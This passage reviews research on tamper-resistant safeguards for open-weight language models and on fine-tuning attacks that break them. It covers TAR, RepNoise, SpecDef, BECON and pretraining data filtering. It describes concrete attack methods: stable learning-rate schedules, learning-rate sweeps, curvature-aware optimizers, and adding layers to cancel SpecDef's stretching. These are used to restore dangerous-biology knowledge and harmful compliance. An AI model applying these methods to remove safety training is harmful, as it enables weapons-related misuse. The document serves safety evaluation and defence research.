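Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. This explanation fits the earlier analysis of learning rates that are too high for the local curvature.

The six simulated attackers all followed the same learning-rate schedule, so TAR's outer loop could succeed against them by making the start of that schedule unstable. When Qi and colleagues used a schedule that kept the early steps stable, the spike in loss mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero, whereas it had never gone below 7 in the developers' own 1,000-step test. The attack recovered most of the restricted knowledge in every run, with the same data and the same number of steps. Attacks also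 became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used package.

Unlike MLAC's simulated attacker, TAR's could not adjust their learning rate, which left more room for this kind of false success.

### Hidden knowledge and damaged abilities

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can show whether a defence has removed knowledge or only hidden it, because data that do not contain the knowledge should not restore it once it is gone. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the retain set, the text whose content TAR is supposed to preserve, and accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. RepNoise lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

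The RepNoise result is easier to interpret, because TAR's retain set may have included text relevant to the questions. That set came from a collection filtered for relevance to biology, whose passages a language model had sorted into cellular biology and everything else. Still, the retained text is unlikely to have taught the model most of the answers within 1,000 steps, so hidden knowledge is the better explanation. In the developers' test with economics texts, accuracy on the restricted questions barely changed, but that test used a learning rate only a tenth as high.

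Testers could draw some knowledge out of the first published version of TAR's biosecurity model without changing its weights. The model scored about 25% when they read its answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, but over 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full written answers. TAR's developers then released a second version, for reasons explained below, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that it no longer had this weakness.

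The wider tests also revealed damage that the original evaluation had missed.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

TAR's developers had measured usefulness with a test like the one in the top row, where the loss is about ten points. The defended models could do almost no mathematics, and Qi and colleagues found that they often produced nonsense. Fixing the leak seems to have made the second release worse at ordinary biology. It gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its answers scored 16.4 on a measure of unnatural text calculated with another language model, compared with 5.0 for the first release and 3.8 for the undefended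 model.

The last row concerns a different safeguard. The biosecurity version of TAR was not meant to improve refusals, but the model answered other kinds of harmful requests more often than before. In the bilevel problem, a developer who measures usefulness with a single multiple-choice test can badly underestimate K, the usefulness lost to the safeguard.

### The developers' reply

The revised TAR paper accepts two of these findings and explains them. The leak came from the retain set, whose instruction-following examples included a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to suppress, so training had reinforced some of it. The developers cleaned the data and retrained the model with the same method and settings.

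The developers had missed the dependence on the random seed because a software component that distributes training data among processors was replacing their seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks used only data orders that had also occurred in the simulation. After fixing this fault, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times and saw the same variability as Qi and colleagues.

They also found that the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, which diverged only after that. Nearly all their other attacks were also stable at 500 steps. The revised results are averages over three seeds. They point out that TAR had simulated only 64 steps, so 500 is still a considerable extension.

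The reply and the critique are mostly compatible, since the revised claim covers attacks of hundreds of steps and the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues ran lasted 1,000. But the revised claim is much narrower than the original paper's, which reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims about their defences. They compare defences to safes, which can earn a rating for withstanding an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time without implying that the safe cannot be opened. A developer could likewise state which changes to the weights a defence is meant to withstand, and for how long. Testers should then design attacks for that particular defence, repeat them with different seeds and report the worst result. The original TAR evaluation averaged results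 over 28 attacks, including only two that used low-rank fine-tuning, both of which broke the defence.

Qi and colleagues also see value in defences for the safety regime, which promise only that ordinary fine-tuning won't remove a safeguard by accident.

### A sweep of learning rates

Later tests cast doubt on the 500-step figure. Rosati and colleagues attacked nine defences that modify an already trained model, including TAR, at five learning rates. For each, they counted the training steps needed to raise accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, averaged over three seeds. They also attacked a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data from the start.

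| Learning rate | Undefended model | TAR | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 steps | not reached (31% after 510 steps) | no result |
| 0.000005 | 30 steps | 126 steps | no result |
| 0.000008 | 20 steps | 76 steps | no result |
| 0.00001 | 20 steps | 66 steps | not reached (48% after 510 steps) |
| 0.00003 | 10 steps | 66 steps | 126 steps |

The attacker chooses the learning rate, so TAR should be judged by the fastest attack on each model. By that measure, it increased the attacker's work from 10 steps to 66. A test at only the lowest rate would make TAR look very effective, since accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps. A rate five times higher broke it in 126 steps.

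TAR slowed the attack at every rate, by a factor of three to seven at the four highest. Part of the delay arose because the TAR model started at 29% and the undefended one at 48%. TAR also lasted longer than the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP questions, which lasted 23 steps at the highest rate. But GradDiff, a simpler unlearning method that simulates no attacks, lasted 50 steps at that rate and 70 at the next highest, where TAR lasted 66. Against these attacks, most of TAR's elaborate simulation seems to have added little protection.

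The 66-step result is hard to reconcile with the stability that TAR's developers found at 500 steps. An unfamiliar learning rate cannot fully explain the difference, because the highest rate in the sweep lies between the two that TAR simulated. The models in the sweep are listed as versions of Llama-3.1, while TAR's developers used Llama-3, and other details of the attacks may also differ. The results do not isolate which difference matters. A defence would be difficult to certify if its lifetime could fall from over 500 steps to 66 for unidentified reasons.

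The model trained on filtered data withstood about twice as many training steps as TAR at the highest learning rate. Its even better result at 0.00001 is probably due in part to the low learning rate instead of the filtering, since that is about the lowest rate at which the unfiltered version of the same model learns effectively. This limit is also why there are no results at lower rates. The filtered model is also a different model from Llama, so comparing its step counts with the others gives only a rough idea of how much filtering helps.

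Rosati and colleagues also tried optimizers that take curvature into account, which TAR had not simulated, and report that these undid the earlier defences very easily.

### Tuned attacks on 21 models

Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Part of the problem is that each paper uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* replaces these with a common set.

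Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine attacks: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one that alters the model's internal activations while it runs. For each pairing of a model and an attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, making 7,560 trials in total. They then kept the most harmful result that met their limit on how much usefulness the model could lose. This estimates what a patient attacker could achieve with known methods, although one with a better idea might achieve more.

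Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. Of these, TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a difficult general-knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of this drop of about 0.27, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

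The low starting point affects how to read the harmfulness score. The limit on lost usefulness is relative to the model before the attack, so an attack on TAR could count as successful while leaving the model with a general-knowledge score of about 0.16. Such a model might be of little use to an attacker who wants help with a difficult task, or to anyone who downloaded it for honest purposes.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with about eight billion weights each. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With Booster, which simulates a single harmful step, two of the models scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores below 0.1, yet their harmfulness scores after attack were still at least 0.70.

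Hossain and colleagues tested the gap between simulated and real attackers more directly. They weakened a low-rank attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of the examples harmful, and tuned Booster and a version of TAR to work best against it. They then attacked the resulting models with both the weak and full-strength versions. The tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and the tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

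These defences can evidently work against the attack they were tuned for, but not against a much stronger one. The weak attack resembles an accident, such as a company training on data that contain a few harmful examples, so the Booster result is encouraging for the safety regime.

*TamperBench* measured whether models comply with harmful requests, so its results are less informative about defences that aim to remove knowledge, which is TAR's main purpose. None of the fine-tuning tests described here covers newer defences such as SEAM, AntiDote or PATCHER. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks involving no training also got past TAR and SEAM, and that SEAM was usually more vulnerable.

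### Scoring the whole attack

Measuring a model only before and after an attack hides how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure called the tamper resistance integral, which follows the model throughout. At each check during the attack, they compute

score = (1 − accuracy on dangerous-biology questions) × (average accuracy on general tests)

The integral is the area under this score over the course of the attack, which equals the average score if the attack's length counts as 1. Suppose a model keeps a general accuracy of 0.6 and the attack raises its accuracy on dangerous biology from 25% to 65%. If the jump comes at step 400 of 500, the integral is about 0.40. If it comes at step 50, the integral is about 0.23. A test at the end of the attack would give the same score in both cases.

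Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models with four 500-step attacks adapted from the TAR paper, checking each model every 100 steps. TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. The next-lowest score was 0.194, and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the dangerous-biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Its average general accuracy, 0.144, was also well below chance on four-option questions. A model that scores so far below chance on both is probably failing to give usable answers at all, which fits the nonsense that Qi and colleagues saw. This failure raises the safety factor in TAR's overall score and lowers the accuracy factor.

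Small differences in the integral mean little. Latent adversarial training, another defence, scored 0.321, which is 0.005 above the undefended model, but changing the number of examples per training step shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022. Each check also used only 100 questions per test, so a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The integral also rests on a debatable assumption about what a defender wants, because it penalizes any loss of general ability during the attack, including the damage that SEAM is designed to cause. *TamperBench* does not count an attack that ruins the model as a success. A defence that leaves the model fully useful at release but makes it collapse under attack would do well in *TamperBench* and could score poorly on the integral. The *TamperBench* rule seems more appropriate for judging an attacker's gains,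 provided that testers separately report how useful the released model is.

### Weak simulation or an unattainable goal

There is good evidence that poor simulation caused some of these failures. TAR simulated only short, similar runs, and its resistance improved when the developers made them longer or more varied. The tuned Booster's success against a weak attack also supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, a developer with more computing power and more varied simulated attackers could build a defence that lasts.

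The failures would look much the same if no useful model could resist retraining for long. At the highest rate in the learning-rate sweep, all nine defences that modify a trained model failed within 20 to 66 steps, although they work in different ways and most simulate no attack. Retraining on harmless data could undo both TAR and RepNoise, so the attacker apparently had little to rebuild. If a defence keeps the model useful by leaving most of its knowledge in place, better simulation might delay the attacker without changing the outcome. Both explanations could be true, with poor simulation hiding a limit that better defences would eventually reach.

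The tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because each successful attack shows only that one particular set of released weights can be broken. The claim that no lasting defence exists covers every set of weights a developer could release, so breaking nine defences, or many more, does not prove it.

A repeated contest would be more informative. The developer would add each successful attack to the simulation and retrain the model, and an independent tester would then search for a new attack. If the tester needed more and more steps while the model stayed equally useful, weak simulation would be the better explanation. The mixed attack on TAR amounts to one round of such a contest, with the developers as both attacker and defender. None of these studies ran many rounds with a separate attacker. Even if the number of steps stopped rising, a crude gradient could have stalled the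 developer's search, so only a mathematical argument covering every possible release could rule out a better defence.

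## Is there a limit on how far a change to the weights can slow later training?

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues sought a mathematical limit on defences that leave the attacker's goal reachable but slow training towards it. They built a defence that appears to slow training as much as the developer likes. They also argued, partly by proof, that an attacker can reverse any defence of this kind by enlarging the model, and that the enlargement needed grows only slowly as the defence gets stronger.

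### The same model can be quick or slow to train

Suppose the harmful loss depends on two weights and has curvature 30 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The steep direction limits the learning rate, so the attacker uses η = 1/30. The first weight reaches its best value in one step. The second weight's error shrinks by only 0.033% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 13,800 steps.

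If we multiply the first weight by √30 (about 5.5) and the second by 0.1, and write the loss in terms of the results, the curvature is 1 in both directions. An attacker with η = 1 then reaches the optimum in a single step. Only the units of the weights have changed. The model is the same, since every setting of the weights still gives the same outputs.

The speed of training therefore depends on how the weights represent the model as well as on what the model does. A defender can exploit this by releasing a model in coordinates that slow training, and an attacker can try to find better ones. Finding them is trivial with two weights, but with billions the Hessian is too large to write down, so the search could take a lot of compute.

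Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α doesn't change such a network's outputs. They proved that a suitable α can make the largest curvature of the loss at a minimum as high as one likes. They wanted to explain why trained networks work on new data, and concluded that most definitions of a "flat" minimum cannot explain it.

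### Why curvature is the only lever left

Rosati and colleagues start from two classical results about the number of training steps. In these results, L is the largest curvature, d is the distance from the released weights to the point where training ends, and ε is the error the attacker will accept.

plain gradient descent, any smooth loss: (L × d)² / ε² steps

accelerated gradient descent, convex loss: √(2L × d² / ε) − 1 steps

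The symbol ε is the remaining slope in the first line and the remaining gap in the loss in the second. If L rises a hundredfold, the first count grows by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of ten.

A defender could try to slow the attacker by changing d or L, or by releasing weights near a bad local minimum, where training gets stuck while the harmful loss is still high. Rosati and colleagues reject bad minima for three reasons. Theoretical work on large networks suggests that such minima are rare, finding one is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape one by adding noise to the training.

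They reject increasing the distance because pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks and earlier defences that tried to push the weights further away failed. They also reject making the gradients noisy, which has failed as a defence in related problems. They consider flattening the loss unpromising because low curvature lets the attacker take larger steps, so the remaining option is to raise L.

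### From a layer's weights to the curvature

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. The matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. The largest is σ₁.

A chain of single weights shows why a large stretch produces high curvature:

output = w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x

The Hessian entry for w₁ and w₃ measures how fast the slope with respect to one weight changes as the other weight changes, and here it equals w₂ × x. If x is 1 and w₂ rises from 2 to 2,000, the entry also rises from 2 to 2,000. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as the absolute value of any of its entries, so the largest curvature is at least 2,000.

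For a real network, Rosati and colleagues look for a block of the Hessian that is a product of three matrices, A, W and C, with the layer's weight matrix W in the middle. They prove that

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the outer matrices. The cosines measure how closely the stretching directions of the three matrices align, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If either cosine is zero, the bound gives no information. Otherwise, raising σ₁(W) with the other factors fixed raises the minimum curvature proportionally.

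Tests of the bound used tiny networks with four units per layer, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. In one set of 30 random networks, increasing the stretch of the middle layer from 10 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature, averaged over the networks, from 7.8 to 580. The bound gave 3.4 and 309, roughly half the true values.

### SpecDef

In Rosati and colleagues' defence, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), the developer multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers, usually the top 25 in each, by a factor α. After each altered layer, the developer inserts a new one that shrinks the same directions by a factor of α. In the chain above, w₂ becomes α × w₂ and the new layer is 1/α, so the output stays the same apart from rounding errors. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model took under 15 seconds. With α at one billion, scores on four general tests moved by at most one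 point.

The new layer creates a direction of extreme curvature, which limits the learning rate for every other weight. For example, a stretched weight of 1,000 might be followed by a shrinking weight of 0.001, giving a product of 1, when the attacker wants a product of 2. With a squared-error loss, the curvature along the shrinking weight is 1,000², or a million, so training diverges unless the learning rate η is below 0.000002. With η = 0.000001, the attacker gets the product right in one step, so this pair of weights is not itself slow to train. But a weight elsewhere in the model with curvature 1 then needs about 690,000 steps to halve its error.

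Rounding also limits how far the attacker can lower the learning rate. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models stop learning when the rate falls below about 0.000001. If α is large enough, any rate high enough to have an effect ruins the model.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B after an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed its knowledge of dangerous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored accuracy to 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates ruined the model, after 10 to 13 steps on average, and accuracy stayed below 25%. A model counted as ruined when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

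Training the model to answer harmful requests was harder to block, and it took α = 1,000,000 to make every run fail at every rate. On the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss model, low-rank fine-tuning could still succeed at α = 1,000 but failed at α = 10,000.

Too small a multiplier can help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable. With RepNoise, the earlier defence that turns representations of harmful text into noise, 10% of the model's answers were harmful after about 2,600 steps of the attack at the lowest learning rate. After Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with α = 1,000, the same attack made 70% of answers harmful in 40 steps.

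Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers that adapt to curvature, which might do the rescaling automatically for an attacker. The most effective, Muon, made some progress at α = 10,000 but ruined the model in every run at α = 100,000. Their explanation is that most of SpecDef's curvature involves pairs of weights in different layers, whereas many practical optimizers adjust each weight or each layer separately.

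SpecDef blocks harmless training as thoroughly as harmful training, so a company can't fine-tune the model on its own documents. This removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and see SpecDef mainly as a protection against accidents.

### The limit theorem

SpecDef is also easy to spot. Rosati and colleagues say it isn't secure as built, because an attacker who recognizes the added layers can cancel their effect. They prove a result that doesn't depend on the attacker recognizing the change, since a developer might disguise it better.

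Suppose the released model has n layers and the largest singular value in any of them is M. The attacker can rewrite the model, without changing its outputs, so that no singular value exceeds M^(1/k). This takes at most (k − 1) × n additional linear layers.

The arithmetic behind the theorem is simple. A stretch of one million is the same as three stretches of 100 in a row, so three layers can share what one layer did. For a model with 32 layers and M = 1,000,000, the theorem gives:

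| k | Largest singular value afterwards | Most layers the attacker has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 64 |
| 6 | 10 | 160 |

If the defender squares the multiplier M, from a million to a trillion, the attacker reaches 100 with k = 6 instead of k = 3. Squaring M only doubles k, so the number of added layers grows with the logarithm of M. The number format also limits M. The largest value that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸, and even from there the attacker gets below 100 with k = 20.

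### What the attack cost in practice

Rosati and colleagues first tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with a single layer altered. One added layer was enough to restore training at a multiplier of 100,000, but a multiplier of a million required two and a billion required three. These results fit the theorem well, since training recovered whenever the remaining stretch predicted by the theorem was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more.

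They then altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful training. SpecDef itself enlarged the model from 360 million weights to 876 million, and undoing it required a further increase:

| Multiplier α | Reported growth in model size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

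This is faster than logarithmic growth, which would raise the factor only from 4 at the first multiplier to 5.6 at the last. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate stretches in many layers multiply together and make the network unstable, so each has to be smaller than in the single-layer test. The last figure is doubtful, however, because they report 4.99 billion weights for the final model, which is 5.7 times 876 million, and its memory use also rose 5.7 times.

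Either way, the attack was affordable, with each training step taking at most 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing convergence may deter attackers with little skill or money but offers no security against a state that wants a weapon.

### Which steps are proved

The reduction from M to M^(1/k) and the lower bound on curvature are both theorems. The links between them and the speed of an actual attack are less well established.

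The two step counts at the start of the argument give a number of steps that is always enough, although Rosati and colleagues call them lower bounds. For a single weight with curvature 30, one unit from its best value, the first formula allows 90,000 steps to bring the slope down to 0.1, but training with η = 1/30 takes only one. Raising L therefore increases the number of steps the formula allows without necessarily slowing training. The accelerated method does have a matching lower bound, since no method that uses only gradients can do better on every convex loss. But that bound applies to the worst convex loss, and a given model's harmful loss may be much easier to minimize. The claim that SpecDef slows training therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

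A guarantee suits the attacker's side of the argument, because it means that low curvature ensures fast training. But the limit theorem lowers singular values, and this alone need not lower the curvature. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that, in purely linear networks, the curvature at a minimum can be arbitrarily high if one of the matrices is small enough. SpecDef's shrinking layer is small in this way. Suppose a weight of 1,000,000 is followed by one of 0.000001. The curvature along the small weight is 10¹², and it stays at 10¹² if three weights of 100 replace the large one. Training did recover in the experiments, so a fuller proof may be possible, but the published proof omits the step from lower singular values to lower curvature.

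The proof that SpecDef raises curvature has a smaller error. It uses a block of the Hessian that contains both the enlarged matrix and the shrinking layer, so α and 1/α cancel. The numerical check uses a different block, which does grow, and the conclusion still holds.

The claim to cover all convergence-rate defences rests on a process of elimination. Rosati and colleagues assume that the training data are bounded and that the fixed parts of the network, such as its activation functions, have bounded first and second derivatives. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can make the curvature arbitrarily large. But a defender may not need unlimited curvature. A fixed thousandfold slowdown would be valuable, and the proof does not rule out getting it some other way. At a key point in the proof, Rosati and colleagues say they "do not know" of any alternatives to large singular values.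 Their case against relying on bad minima or distance is a review of earlier findings, with no theorem that covers every possible release.

Rosati and colleagues found that existing defences such as TAR barely change the singular values of the weights and seem to work by making the loss locally flat for harmful data. The limit theorem concerns large stretches, so it does not cover these flat regions. The evidence against these defences is still experimental, and includes an attack by Rosati and colleagues that exploits the flatness.

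The smoothness assumption requires the slope to change at a limited rate everywhere, which is false at the kinks of some common activation functions. The analysis covers training on the full dataset at each step, while real attacks use small random batches and adaptive optimizers. The curvature bound applies to the network's output, and it carries over to the loss only while the model is far from fitting the harmful data. Near the end of an attack, another part of the Hessian can dominate.

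### Slowing one task and sparing the rest

Unlike SpecDef, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) tries to make only the harmful task slow to learn, by raising that task's condition number, κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the two-weight example, κ is 3,000. If the same model had curvatures of 30 and 10 on data for a useful task, κ for that task would be 3, and shrinking the slow error a hundredfold would take 12 steps instead of 13,800. The experiments used linear models and image networks, where the developer can shape the features so that κ is high for one dataset and low for another.

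The theory behind this method has the same weakness as the step counts above. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) argues that a high condition number κ is necessary for slow training but does not ensure it, because the usual formula gives only an upper bound on the remaining error. In the two-weight example, κ is 3,000 wherever the error lies. Suppose the harmful loss at release is 1 above its minimum. Training takes one step if all the error lies along the steep weight, where the slope is 7.7, but thousands of steps if it all lies along the flat weight, where the slope is 0.14.

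The slope at the released weights therefore matters too. On a convex loss, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at most η times the slope squared. With η = 1/30 and a slope of 0.14, that is at most 0.00067 per step, so lowering the loss by 1 takes at least 1,500 steps. This bound holds for an attacker who keeps the same coordinates and learning rate. The general version in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* assumes strong convexity and full-dataset training, and it depends on the slope at every point along the attack. A defender can measure the slope at release but has less control over the slopes later in the attack.

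The resulting method, BECON, has one term for flatness and one for the condition number κ. In a test on Llama-2-7B where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9% of answers harmful. The condition-number term alone lowered this to 20.1%, the flatness term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

The protection wore off against an attacker who trained only on harmful data. The table shows the share of harmful answers after low-rank fine-tuning runs of different lengths.

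| Passes over the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 had a similar effect, increasing BECON's score from 1.0% to 54.8%. The paper acknowledges that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it, and suggests that the three defences' similar final scores reflect the limit described by Rosati and colleagues. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm the theorem, since BECON relies largely on flat regions. BECON also lowered results on two of four general tests by about four to five points, though most harmless fine-tuning still worked.

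### Knowledge the model never had

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, or could easily express it, and then make that material harder to recover. If the facts were never in the weights, no change of coordinates can recover them, so the attacker has to supply them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the pretraining data. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from dangerous-biology papers. About 92% of pretraining documents passed without further checks. In the strictest version, they discarded everything flagged. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. In total, the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

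O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on tests of dangerous biology. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand.

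In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model reached 60% accuracy after 126 steps. This seems to contradict the result above, but the two attacks used different data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on biology texts, while Rosati and colleagues trained on about 1,000 questions from the same multiple-choice test that they used for scoring. Training on such questions can teach a model both the biology and how to answer that kind of question, so part of the gain may not be dangerous knowledge. Well-chosen data may also restore knowledge much faster than ordinary text. Until someone runs both attacks with the same measure of success, the 10,000-step figure is best read as applying only to training on text.

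Filtering training data could be seen as increasing the distance between a model's starting weights and good settings for a task. Distance is one of the factors that Rosati and colleagues set aside, because pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks. But that observation is about models trained on nearly everything, and a model trained without text about a subject may start much further away.

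The attacker's main obstacle is then data. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per word fragment. A single H100, a common data-centre chip, could do that in about nine hours at 40% of its peak speed. An attacker could train for much longer, so the protection depends on how hard it is to collect good training data and how much of it the model needs.

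Even after filtering, an attacker can put the removed material in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the material in the prompt.

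### Locks on the weights

The limit theorem assumes an attacker who can read the weights, rewrite them and train the result. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work study three technologies that would restrict some of these abilities, but they test none of them.

Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running, so a developer could send the key to an encrypted model only to chips that run the model without allowing training. Functional encryption lets a key holder learn only the result of one specified computation on encrypted data, so in principle a user could get a model's answers without seeing its weights. Model compilation would turn the model into a program that runs as intended but is hard to alter.

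In the game, such locks reduce the set of attacks available to the follower instead of slowing each attack. But a developer who uses one no longer publishes the weights in the usual sense. Researchers could not inspect them freely, and companies could adapt the model only in ways the lock allows. A locked model would still answer questions, so an attacker could train another model on its answers.
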